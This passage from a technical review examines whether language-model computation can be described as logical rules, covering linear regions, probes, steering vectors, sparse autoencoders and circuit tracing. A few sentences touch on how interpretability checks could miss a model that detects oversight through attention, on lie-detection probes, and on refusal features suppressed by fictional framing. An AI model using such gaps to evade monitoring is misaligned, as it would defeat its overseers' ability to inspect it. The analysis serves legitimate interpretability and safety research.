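regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k neurons out of n. For three neurons and two inputs this is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. If there are at least as many inputs as neurons, the maximum is 2ⁿ, which means that every on/off pattern can occur. With 10 inputs and 100 neurons it is about 19 trillion. Each MLP layer of GPT-2 small has 768 inputs and 3,072 neurons, and a ReLU layer of that shape could have more than 10⁷⁴⁸ regions.

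Adding layers can multiply the number of linear regions. Huchette and colleagues describe a network with a single input between 0 and 1 and four neurons per layer. Each layer computes a zigzag of four straight pieces, each covering the full range from 0 to 1. The next layer therefore fits a complete zigzag into every piece, so L layers produce 4ᴸ pieces. Ten such layers, with 40 neurons in total, produce 1,048,576 pieces, whereas 40 neurons in one layer can produce at most 41. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (2026) derives exponential growth with depth for transformers too.

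These are maximums, and reaching them takes carefully chosen weights. According to Huchette and colleagues' survey, Hanin and Rolnick showed in 2019 that networks with typical random starting weights have far fewer regions. Along a straight line through the input space, the average number of regions grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, whatever the depth. Hanin and Rolnick also argued that training is unlikely to change these counts much. But their bound on the number of regions in the whole input space grows as the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs, so the bound is enormous for a language model.

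An analyst could instead list only the cases that real inputs use, as Chu and colleagues' method does. They trained a network with ten hidden neurons to tell pictures of ankle boots from pictures of bags. On 8,000 training images, it used 78 of the 1,024 possible cases. When they constrained the same architecture to have sparse, non-negative weights, the trained network used only three cases and was just as accurate on new images (99.9%). A single linear classifier got 99.7%. Almost none of the 78 cases were needed, so the number of cases a network uses is a poor guide to how much logic its task requires.

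In larger networks, even the list of linear regions that the data fall in is long. Huchette and colleagues cite several studies in which each training example typically had its own region, so such a list would be little more than a list of the training examples.

### Why the exact result supports so little

The list of cases is just as exact for an untrained network with random weights, so it can't be evidence that training produces logic over meaningful features.

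The conditions in the list also need not correspond to any property a person could name, because each is an inequality that specifies only whether some neuron's weighted sum is above or below zero. For example, one neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles. A reader could not tell from a rule that begins "IF this neuron is on" which of the two the network had detected, and a rule for refusal could have thousands of such conditions. A condition would be meaningful if the neuron's weights lined up with a feature such as "this request is harmful", but this would need separate evidence.

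Finally, each case ends in a linear function, so the output still depends on how strong the inputs are. The on/off pattern only determines which weights apply to them. Two requests can turn on exactly the same neurons and still get different outputs because one is more dangerous than the other.

For real transformers, the list isn't exact. GPT-2's neurons use GELU, a smooth curve that approaches 0 for very negative inputs and approaches the input for very positive ones. It bends in between, where an input of 1 gives 0.84 and an input of −1 gives −0.16. Many newer models use gated units, which multiply two weighted sums after passing one through a curve, so their output isn't linear even when the gate is fully open. Attention layers compute their weights with exponentials (the softmax function) and multiply them by other quantities that also depend on the input. Normalisation layers divide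 each vector by a measure of its own size. A transformer is therefore only approximately piecewise linear, and the approximation is worst where neurons are close to switching.

### The polytope proposal of 2022

In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed using linear regions as the basic unit for interpreting networks. They call these regions polytopes, a general name for flat-sided shapes. They were motivated by finding that multiplying a layer's activations by a constant in InceptionV1 could change the predicted class, in one case from cougar to cheetah, which would not happen in a purely linear network. A direction therefore keeps its meaning only over a certain range of strengths, and they hoped that polytope boundaries would mark that range.

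Black and colleagues label each polytope with a "spline code", a string of ones and zeros that records which neurons are on. Two polytopes that share a boundary differ in one digit and usually apply similar linear functions. They therefore suggest that a feature might be a group of nearby polytopes, which avoids listing the polytopes one by one.

The experiments gave the idea some support. Spline codes from GPT-2 small fell into clusters with related meanings, such as words for groups of patients in medical trials, even though the codes omit the size of every activation. Each code still implies a long list of inequalities, so it keeps much of the information about size. In InceptionV1, boundaries were slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class, a difference that was absent in an untrained copy. The prediction about strength had less support.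 Boundaries were dense where the activations were scaled down, but scaling the activations up often changed the class in places with few boundaries.

Black and colleagues also found directions that mostly kept a single meaning across polytopes, which suggests that directions are a reasonable unit of analysis. They were "not sure" whether the benefits of their approach outweighed its drawbacks, and they left open how to extend it to attention. Directions have remained the usual unit.

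### Stable regions are larger than polytopes

Later experiments suggest that crossing most polytope boundaries has little effect on a language model's output. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They recorded the last token's activations after the first layer, A for one prompt and B for the other. They then ran the model with A replaced by the mixture A + α(B − A), for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and measured how much the output changed.

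For dissimilar prompts in the small model Qwen2-0.5B, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat stretches stable regions. Between the two ends of a typical mixture, hundreds or thousands of the last layer's 4,864 gates changed sign, although the output seemed to cross only one boundary. A stable region therefore appears to contain many polytopes. The jumps were sharper in larger models and sharpened during training, while randomly initialised models showed almost none. Janiak and colleagues call their evidence on size indirect, and they did not see the same behaviour in Google's Gemma models.

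This is more favorable to the logical picture than the polytope counts are, because a huge list of cases might shrink to a manageable number of regions. But the regions may mostly reflect the current word and the prediction that follows from it. Pairs of prompts with no sharp jump between them consistently had the same last token, and pairs with the sharpest jumps had different ones. The output also varied within a region, changing steadily between similar prompts such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust".

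Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, traced the flat stretches in GPT-2 Large to the MLP layers. The flat stretches disappeared when they held the MLP outputs constant during the mixing, but holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. They also found that neurons switched on or off more often near the jumps. Neuron switching is therefore related to the larger boundaries, even though most switches have little visible effect.

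The jumps could come from error correction, which a network would need for long chains of logic. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* by checking whether the network responds differently to feature directions than to other directions. They found candidate feature directions by comparing average activations on contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then rotated a token's activations towards one direction, another, or a mixture of the two, and recorded how far they could go before the later layers responded strongly.

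At one extreme, only the overall size of the change matters, and an even mixture of two directions triggers the response at the same distance as a single direction, after adjusting for how sensitive the model is to each. At the other extreme, each feature has its own threshold and crossing either one is enough, so the response is a logical OR. The mixture then has to go 41% further, because a mixed change of length 1 moves only 1/√2 along each direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim express the result as an exponent p, which is 2 in the first case and infinite in the second. An even mixture triggers the response at √2 · 2^(−1/p) times the distance needed along a single direction.

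For the contrasting-prompt directions in Gemma-2-9B, the median p was 2.30, compared with 2.02 for random directions, and five other models gave similar results. With an exponent of 2.3, the mixture has to go about 5% further. Feature directions seem special, but the response is much closer to a graded total than to an OR. The effect could be larger for the model's true features, which these directions only approximate. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, but it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the directions were about 37 degrees off. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also acknowledge that the plateaus may reflect general robustness rather than error correction.

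### Binary routing in GPT-2

*The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) makes the most direct case that on/off patterns of neurons matter in a language model. Balogh argues that the MLP layers of GPT-2 small perform "binary routing of continuous signals", in which the network makes a yes/no decision about whether a token needs nonlinear processing, and continuous values determine what that processing does.

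Balogh first fitted the best linear approximation to each MLP layer, using text from Wikipedia, and treated the remaining error as the layer's nonlinear part. If this part were a smooth function of the input, a polynomial might predict it. Polynomials of degree 2 to 7 predicted it poorly on the most nonlinear tenth of tokens, with an R² of at most 0.06 in layer 9 and 0.26 in layer 11, the last layer. Sorting the layer 9 tokens into clusters and fitting a polynomial to each did not help, and the best cluster had an R² of 0.021. These results are evidence against a low-degree polynomial but not for logic, because a sum of many bent lines is also hard to fit with such a polynomial, even if no neuron acts as a switch.

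The positive evidence comes from eight neurons in the last layer. Balogh counted a neuron as on if its output exceeded 0.1. Seven "default" neurons were on for 75% to 99% of the tokens that the layer processed most linearly, but for only 16% to 26% of the most nonlinear ones. An "exception" neuron, number 2123, was on for 0.4% of the most linear tokens and 80.7% of the most nonlinear ones. To see whether this pattern mattered, Balogh deleted the layer's entire output and measured the rise in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model chooses between.

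| Default neurons on | Share of tokens | Exception neuron on | Rise in perplexity without the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 43.3% |
| 1 | 3.8% | 83.6% | 32.6% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 31.6% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 24.4% | 26.7% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 19.1% |
| 5 | 19.1% | 4.5% | 17.6% |
| 6 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 14.7% |
| 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% |

The layer clearly matters more when fewer of the seven default neurons are on. But the perplexity increase from deleting it falls gradually as the number of neurons on rises from zero to seven, whereas a switch would produce only two levels. About 72% of tokens have between one and six of these neurons on. Even when all seven are on, deleting the layer raises perplexity by 10.1%, although Balogh describes its contribution in that case as noise.

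Balogh compared the pattern with 1,000 random groups, each containing seven frequently active neurons and one rarely active neuron. The eighth neuron's firing rate depended less on the other seven in every random group than in the real one. The largest difference in a random group was 53.5 percentage points, compared with 94 in the real group. This comparison is somewhat unfair because Balogh chose the real neurons out of 3,072 for how much their firing rates shifted, but did not choose the random groups that way.

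The deletion experiment also doesn't show that the eight neurons do any routing. It removes the whole layer, so it shows only that the number of active default neurons predicts how much the layer matters. When Balogh removed the exception neuron alone, perplexity changed by less than 0.1% at every level, and forcing it on had no measurable effect. Balogh therefore calls the exception neuron diagnostic, not causal. Switching the default neurons themselves would be a better test of routing.

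Balogh also wrote some of the patterns as logical rules, using a mostly different set of eight neurons. One rule was "neuron 2821 is on AND the other seven are off". This pattern was 41 times as common among slightly nonlinear tokens as among the most linear ones, and it picked out words such as "a", "and" and "the". The formula is short and has a recognisable meaning, but Balogh assigned that meaning by looking at examples and did not validate it independently.

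Balogh then tested how much is lost by replacing the same eight neurons' graded activations with on/off values. One task was to predict whether a token was in the most nonlinear quarter. On/off values were right 79.2% of the time and graded values 78.8%, so binarisation did not reduce accuracy. But always answering "no" would be right 75% of the time, so the on/off values removed only about a sixth of that rule's errors. A small decision tree did slightly better, with 80.7% against a baseline of 74.7%. These results show that binarisation preserved a weak signal, but not that eight bits capture the decision.

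The other task was to predict the size of the layer's output. Graded values had an R² of 0.36 and on/off values 0.22, so binarisation lost about 39% of the variance that the graded values explained. Even in Balogh's own account, the on/off values don't suffice. Both tasks also concern how the layer processes a token, not how the model responds, and both use neurons. Binarising learned features would be a closer test of the claim.

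The pattern may be peculiar to one small model. In GPT-2 small, Balogh found it in six of the twelve layers and saw nothing like it in layers 4 to 6. It did not reappear cleanly in GPT-2 Medium or GPT-2 Large. In Medium, neuron 2123 was on for about 2% of tokens regardless of the other seven neurons. This was a weak test because Balogh reused the neuron numbers from GPT-2 small, and neuron 2123 in one model is unrelated to neuron 2123 in another. A fair replication would search each model for its own default and exception neurons. Balogh suggests that a layer with only 3,072 neurons may switch sharply because it has too few neurons for anything smoother, in which case wider layers should show less of the pattern.

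## Probing experiments: what can be read and what is used

Researchers usually use a linear probe to search a network's activations for a property such as "this statement is true". Much of the evidence that networks represent features as directions comes from such probes. But probes can also read combinations of features that a language model has no obvious reason to compute, so a probe's success doesn't by itself show that the model uses that information.

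### Training and testing a probe

A probe for truth starts from a set of statements labelled true or false. The researcher runs each one through the model and records the activation vector x at one layer and one token, often the final full stop. The probe then computes

p = σ(w·x + b),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and p is the estimated probability that the statement is true. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is high for true statements and low for false ones. It usually also penalises large weights, which is known as regularisation. A simpler method sets w to the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. This is the difference of means.

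Researchers test probes on statements held out of training because accuracy on the training statements means very little. An activation vector in the language model LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 numbers, so a probe trained on 2,400 statements has more weights than examples. Such a probe can almost always reproduce its training labels, even if they are random.

A further check is a control task, in which the researcher trains the same kind of probe on the same activations but gives each word an arbitrary label. For example, every statement about Paris might count as "true" and every statement about Lagos as "false". The probe can succeed at this task only by memorising words. If it does almost as well as on the real task, its accuracy there may also come from memorising.

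Random splits can also push a probe's accuracy below chance. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of true and false statements about India, and most of the true ones land in the training set. The held-out statements about India are then mostly false, so a probe that has learned "India means true" can score below 50%. A more demanding test changes the distribution by using new topics or phrasing. A probe trained on statements about cities could learn that statements mentioning China are likely to be true, because China has so many large cities, and this rule would fail on other topics.

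A probe that passes all these tests has found information in the activations, but the model may not use it. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 represents the days of the week in order around a circle. Yet it correctly completed only 8 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", about as many as if it had guessed a day at random.

### The XOR puzzle

If two on/off features are linearly readable, their AND and OR usually are too, because a probe can add the two readings and move the threshold. A single threshold can't compute XOR from those readings, so a linearly readable XOR needs its own direction.

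In December 2023, Rohin Shah suggested that language models might represent XORs even where they had no obvious use for them. Sam Marks ran experiments to disprove this, but reported in early 2024 that Shah was right. Marks used true and false statements about the locations of cities, half of them containing "not", and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. Probes on layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B read XORs of these features with perfect or near-perfect accuracy, including "begins with Alice XOR contains 'not'", which seems useless for predicting text. Marks then removed the average difference in activations between statements with and without "not". A linear probe could no longer read "not" itself, but could still read the XOR. The effect may not be universal, since another researcher's informal test on a different model reached only 75% accuracy for an XOR whose two inputs could each be read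 with over 90% accuracy.

If every XOR were readable, a model with 20 features would also represent more than a million XORs of two or more of them. Probes should also generalise badly. To see why, write "on" as +1 and "off" as −1, and suppose that the activations are

a·v₁ + b·v₂ + k·x·v₃,

where x is the XOR of a and b, the three directions are perpendicular, and k is the strength of the XOR compared with the plain features. A researcher trains a probe for a on data in which b is always off. In these data x always equals a, so the probe cannot tell them apart, and the difference of means points along v₁ + k·v₃. The probe's score is a(1 + k²) in training. When b is on, x equals −a and the score becomes a(1 − k²). If k = 1, the score is always zero and the probe is guessing.

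Real probes usually do better than this. Marks's truth probe, trained only on "Alice" statements, also worked on "Bob" statements, although it transferred less well to statements containing "not". Real probes do better partly because k is well below 1. In LLaMA-2-13B, "not" appeared along the direction in which the activations varied most, "Alice" along the third, and their XOR only from the sixth onwards. With k = 0.3, the score falls only from 1.09 to 0.91.

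XORs may be present in the activations as a by-product. Hänni and colleagues proved that wide random layers make ANDs readable, which makes XORs readable too, since the XOR of a and b is a + b − 2·(a AND b). But Marks repeated the experiments on a copy of the model with shuffled weights and concluded that chance alone was not enough to explain the results. Interference between trained features could make XORs more readable than chance does. If the same neurons help to write features a and b, the vector for a may shift slightly, by δ, whenever b is also on. The activations then contain δ exactly when both features are on, so a probe can read the AND along δ. Marks gave most weight to a similar explanation, in which a probe adds up weak signals from many features that each correlate with the AND.

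Another explanation is that some XORs are useful. Whether "Chicago is not in Madagascar" is true depends on the XOR of "Chicago is in Madagascar" and "the statement contains 'not'". A model might also compute many combinations early on, before it is clear which ones later layers will use. Shah expected both explanations to be partly right.

### Why a probe might prefer the plain feature

Newgas later offered a more exact account, based on the trained toy network that computes every pairwise AND. As in a random layer, its neurons fall into four types for any pair of features: A has positive weights on both, B1 only on feature 1, B2 only on feature 2, and C on neither. Ignoring interference from other features, a probe can read feature 1 and the XOR from the total output of each type as follows:

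feature 1 = 4A + (8/3)B1 − 4B2 − (8/3)C

XOR = (20/3)B1 + (20/3)B2 − (40/3)C

(The paper prints the first formula with B1 and B2 exchanged, which reads feature 2 instead.)

| Features on | A | B1 | B2 | C | Feature 1 readout | XOR readout | Smallest-weight probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
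| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |

Both formulas are exact, but the XOR needs larger weights. Its squared weights add up to 267, compared with 46 for feature 1. A regularised probe therefore tends to favour the plain feature even when the training data don't distinguish between the two.

The last column of the table shows an example in which feature 2 is always off in training, so the probe is fitted to only the first two rows. The probe without a constant term that fits both rows with the smallest sum of squared weights is (10/3)(A + B1 − B2 − C). This probe differs from both of Newgas's formulas, but when feature 2 is on, it still gives 0 without feature 1 and 0.83 with it. It generalises well even though the XOR can be read perfectly from the same neurons.

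Newgas notes that the preference can reverse if the penalty is instead on the absolute size of the weights. The account comes from a small network with clean on/off inputs, so it explains how readable XORs and reliable probes can coexist but doesn't establish that LLaMA's XORs arise this way.

### Features that need more than one direction

Linear probes can read XORs that a model may not need, and they can miss all or part of a feature that isn't a single direction. Engels and colleagues intervened on the best-known example, the circles for days and months. They fitted a map from the activations for the day in the prompt to a point on a circle, then moved the point, for example from Monday to Thursday, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's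 activation. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and in Mistral the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

The circle lies in a plane, so two directions are enough to store it, and thresholds can turn it back into on/off features. On a circle of radius 1, Monday's point projects to 1 along its own direction and the neighbouring days' points project to 0.62, so a threshold of 0.8 isolates Monday. But a logical rule for adding days to these features needs 49 terms, one for each combination of a day and a number of days, and the rule for months needs 144, whereas adding k days on the circle is a rotation by k sevenths of a full turn. The on/off features also lose some information, such as Mistral's placement of "very late on Monday" a little closer to Tuesday.

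In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) replaced layer 28 activations in Llama 3.1 8B with 50 points on a path from one weekday's average activation to another's. When the path followed the curve through the days, the most likely answer moved in order from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. On a straight path, it jumped between days that were not neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day. Averaged over days, months, letters and ages, the outputs strayed 2.8 times as far from the model's normal outputs on the straight path as on the curved one.

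These jumps are evidence against a single direction running from Monday to Thursday, but not against on/off features. The straight path passes through the middle of the circle, where the reading for every day is below its threshold, so on/off features would also leave no day clearly ahead there. Layer 28 is also close to the end of a 32-layer model, where activations should resemble the outputs.

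Graded quantities, such as the mean of a distribution, are harder to replace with a few thresholds because on/off features could only approximate them. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a model that predicts normally distributed numbers, and whose activations follow a curve as the mean goes from 300 to 700. Moving the activations along this curve keeps the spread of the predictions about right, but moving them along a straight line gives predictions centred on 500 that are much too spread out.

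The clearest exception to storing features as directions comes from small recurrent networks, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one token at a time. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Csordás and colleagues on networks trained to repeat a sequence. The smallest networks used a different magnitude, instead of a different direction, to store the token at each position. Csordás and colleagues confirmed this by learning the scale for each position and using it to swap the stored tokens. Larger networks used ordinary linear features.

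A simplified version with two bits shows what such a code does to a logical description. Let the network store a and b in the single number h = 2a + b. One threshold reads a, since a is on when h ≥ 2. But b is on when h is 1 or 3, which takes three thresholds:

b = (h ≥ 1 AND NOT h ≥ 2) OR h ≥ 3.

Reading the last of ten bits would take 1,023 thresholds. A network could instead read the largest bit, subtract its value and repeat, which takes ten steps but mixes logic with arithmetic.

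Lee and colleagues' table of published cases also includes spirals. Several models use them for the numbers in two-digit addition, and Llama 3 70B uses them for the periodic table. In the addition case, Kantamneni and Tegmark intervened by replacing a number's activations with points on a fitted spiral. A spiral combines a circle with a straight axis, so a few extra directions can store it, and thresholds can divide it into bands and sectors. But as with the calendar, a table of on/off cases for addition would be much longer than the geometric rule. Lee and colleagues' table also lists a proposal to represent handwritten digits and the word "an" by centroids instead of directions.

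The table lists deception, harmful behaviour, honesty and refusal as linear, and none of its nonlinear examples is obviously relevant to safety. This is encouraging for the logical picture, but Lee and colleagues point out that many studies choose methods that assume linearity and do not test nonlinear alternatives. They also cite Merullo and colleagues, who found that a linear map could take a model from a country to its capital but not from a company to its chief executive, a pairing that appears less often in training data. If this pattern extends to other features, rare ones such as those involved in sabotage may be less likely to be linear.

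### When steering along a direction fails

Steering is the usual test of whether a direction affects behaviour. The experimenter adds a vector to the activations while the model runs. This vector is typically the difference between the mean activations on examples with and without the behaviour. If the behaviour depended on one direction in the same way for every input, steering would work reliably.

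Steering vectors often don't have the intended effect. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun (2025) tested steering Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets about behaviour and personality. The vector made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the test questions, with a range of 3% to 50% across datasets. Steering tended to be more reliable on datasets where the activation differences between paired training examples pointed in similar directions, and where the two groups of examples were far apart along the average difference.

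In the least reliable datasets, the two groups overlapped along the direction of their average difference, but other linear classifiers separated them completely. Braun scored these classifiers on the same 1,000 activations used to fit them, and each activation has 4,096 dimensions, so almost any labels would have been separable. The separation therefore does not show that these behaviours could be read from the activations but not steered.

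Braun concludes that steering fails when a behaviour's representation isn't close to linear. It might also fail because some datasets mix several behaviours, each of which could have its own direction. Braun also found that seven ways of writing the training prompts produced vectors with cosine similarities as low as 0.07 (0 is perpendicular and 1 is the same direction), but similar results on average. This makes it hard to identify any one of them as the direction the model uses.

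*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) shows a sharper contrast between reading and steering. A probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer of the 26-layer model Gemma-2-2B, but steering in the early layers did nothing. For example, steering at layer 22 could make the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", but steering at layer 13 could not.

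The logit lens predicted the effect of steering better than the probe did. This test applies the model's final output step directly to an earlier layer and checks whether it gives the right word. Across 24 concepts and five models, the best logit lens score had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the effect of steering. Some of this correlation is trivial, because concepts that score zero also can't be steered. Among concepts that score above 0.1, the correlation is about 0.5 in two models and 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three.

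Billa distinguishes three cases: a concept may be absent at a layer, present but not aligned with the output, or present and aligned. Simple steering works only in the third. Billa describes the second case as nonlinear encoding, but the probe's success suggests that the information was often linearly readable there, though not in a direction the output step could use. The early-layer failures are therefore better evidence about whether the output step can use the information than about whether it is encoded linearly.

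Curvature also predicts steering failure. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured the distance between activations along the surface on which they lie, relative to the straight-line distance. This ratio varied considerably between concepts, and a nonlinear steering method improved most on a linear one where the ratio was high. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) measured a different kind of curvature, which is how abruptly the model's output responds to small changes in the steering vector. Across 36 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, the most sensitive directions typically made up 1–5% of the vector's squared length. In every combination, steering with this part alone moved most inputs the wrong way. Removing it improved the generated text in all 25 conditions tested. Some of this curvature would exist even if the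 later layers were linear, because turning scores into probabilities is nonlinear.

Unreliable steering is evidence against one direction controlling a behaviour, but it is also what a logical rule over several features would produce. If a model refused when a request was harmful AND asked for instructions, adding the "harmful" direction would change its decision only on requests that asked for instructions. If the rule were an XOR, adding the same direction would cause refusals on some inputs and prevent them on others. The average success rate over a dataset can't distinguish a logical rule from a curved representation or a badly chosen vector. An experimenter could test for a particular rule by sorting the inputs by their other features and checking whether steering works only where the rule predicts.

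### Which parts of the claim probes support

Probing mainly supports the first part of the claim, that the inputs to a decision are linearly readable. The strongest support comes from probes that work on distributions they weren't trained on, which matters especially for probes meant to detect lying. Even probes that generalize this way don't establish Hänni and colleagues' stricter condition, that each reading stays close to 0 or 1.

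A probe can't show that on/off values suffice, because it applies its own threshold to a graded reading and the network may use the information that the threshold discards. It also can't identify the formula, since a probe can read many combinations of features whether or not the network needs them. The best evidence from interventions so far for causal use concerns calendars and arithmetic, where the geometric rule is shorter than the logical one.

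## Sparse dictionaries and circuit traces: how much of the computation they recover

Researchers can only train a probe for a property they have already thought of, and a probe doesn't show how the network combines that property with others. Sparse dictionaries address the first problem by learning features from unlabelled activations. Circuit tracing addresses the second by estimating how much those features affect one another and the output. Together, the two methods describe part of a language model's computation in terms of linear features.

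### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The matrix E (the encoder) takes one weighted sum of the activations for each feature in the dictionary, and the function σ sets most of the results to zero. The numbers that remain are the features' strengths, f. The columns of D (the decoder) are the dictionary's directions, and the second line adds them up in proportion to their strengths. Training adjusts the matrices and the constants b and c to minimise

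‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of features with non-zero strength),

where a larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction.

A common choice for σ is JumpReLU, which leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. As O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) note in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, this separates deciding whether a feature is active from estimating its strength. A logical description would keep only whether the feature is active and discard its strength.

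A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network, but not what the next layer does with them. A transcoder uses the same two equations to approximate an MLP layer. It is trained to predict the layer's output y from its input x, so the error term becomes ‖y − ŷ‖². *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares the two methods on a model whose MLP layers were built to add up a few known vectors. The average cosine similarity to the true vectors was 52.6% higher for the transcoder's directions than for the autoencoder's.

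### Tracing a circuit step by step

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduces the best-known method for connecting features into circuits and applies it to a small 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic.

They first replace the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For layer l,

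a(l) = JumpReLU(E(l)·x(l))

ŷ(l) = D(1, l)·a(1) + D(2, l)·a(2) + … + D(l, l)·a(l),

where D(k, l) holds what the features of layer k write to layer l. This keeps the circuits short. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" produced a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged into features of the first layer.

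Next, Ameisen and colleagues freeze attention by running the original model on the prompt, recording how strongly each token attends to the others, and holding these weights fixed. They do the same with the divisors in the normalisation layers. Between one feature and the next, the network then only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds.

They then correct the transcoder's errors by adding the difference between the real MLP output and the reconstruction at every layer and token. This correction guarantees that the model reproduces the original's activations and output exactly on this prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the features are right. The error terms appear in the circuit as nodes with outgoing effects but no inputs, so the circuit doesn't explain where they come from.

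Finally, they calculate the effect of each feature s on each later feature t as

(strength of s) × (weight from s to t),

where the weight adds up all the fixed paths from what s writes to what t reads. The effects arriving at t, including those from the prompt's tokens and the error terms, add up to the number that t compares with its threshold. Even a short prompt can produce millions of these effects, so the method keeps only the nodes and connections with the most influence on the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and about a fifth of the explained behaviour. The researchers then group similar features by hand and check the resulting account by changing features in the original model.

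### What kind of computation a trace describes

In a circuit trace, every feature is a thresholded weighted sum of earlier features, which is closer to weighted voting than to AND and OR. For example, the 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". The words "plays" and "sport" activate one group of features, which raises the scores of basketball, football and other sports. The name activates another group, which raises the score of basketball and lowers that of football. Suppressing either group had a large effect on the output but much less effect on the other group. The trace shows these two sets of scores being added, though one could summarise the computation as "asks for a sport AND mentions Michael Jordan".

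Some features behave like AND. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such intermediate steps. A single feature can't compute "the sum is 5" directly from features for the two numbers, for the same reason that one threshold unit can't compute XOR. A feature that is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Features for particular combinations of digits avoid this problem.

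Even in this example, the AND-like features compute only part of the answer. A parallel path estimates the size of the sum, and the model combines "ends in 5" with "about 92" to give 95. When the researchers inhibited the features for the final 6, the answer changed to 98 but stayed approximately the right size.

The method can also miss NOT, since a trace includes only active features and a feature can matter because something has suppressed it. Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features that other features switch off when the model recognises a name. If a fictional framing prevented a refusal in the same way, the refusal features would be inactive and missing from the trace. A researcher can find them by comparing the prompt with a similar one that the model refuses, but must first suspect that the framing suppresses them.

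Attention is a larger gap, because the trace takes it as given. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The trace showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature active on option B. It did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because that happened through attention. Likewise, if a model checked for oversight by attending to certain parts of the prompt, a trace could show the consequences of the check but omit the check itself.

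Later work has made attention easier to analyse, mostly in small or specialised models. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained a model to use fewer attention connections. Across ten traces, accounting for 90% of the attributed effect took 16.1 times fewer token pairs than in ordinary GPT-2. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) replaced both the attention and MLP layers with sparse approximations, each of which explained more than 60% of the variance.

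A trace also covers only one prompt, so it doesn't establish a general rule. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, because the dictionary had split "say 'during'" into narrower features for different contexts. A logical rule would have to join these features with OR, and they became narrower as the dictionary grew. A larger dictionary can therefore reduce the reconstruction error while making the rule longer.

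### How much the features cover

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful recent figures for comparison. The paper trains a cross-layer transcoder for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model with 36 layers. For each token, the transcoder activates the 360 features with the largest outputs across all layers.

| Measure | Anthropic's models | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
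| Reconstruction error of MLP outputs | 11.5% (18-layer model), 21.7% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 27.1% |
| Same top token with all MLP layers replaced | 50% (18-layer model) | not reported |
| Completeness score | 0.80 (one prompt) | 0.90 (average of 100 prompts) |
| Replacement score | 0.61 (one prompt) | 0.62 (average of 100 prompts) |

Reconstruction error is the share of the MLP outputs' variance that the transcoder leaves unexplained. It varies widely between layers, which the average doesn't show. When Zhuo and colleagues gave every layer the same number of active features, the error was below 4% in the last layer but above 40% in layers 15 to 19. Choosing features across all layers reduced the error in those middle layers by less than two percentage points. Ameisen and colleagues found their more abstract features mainly in the middle layers of their own models, so coverage may be worst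 in the layers most likely to contain features such as "this request is harmful".

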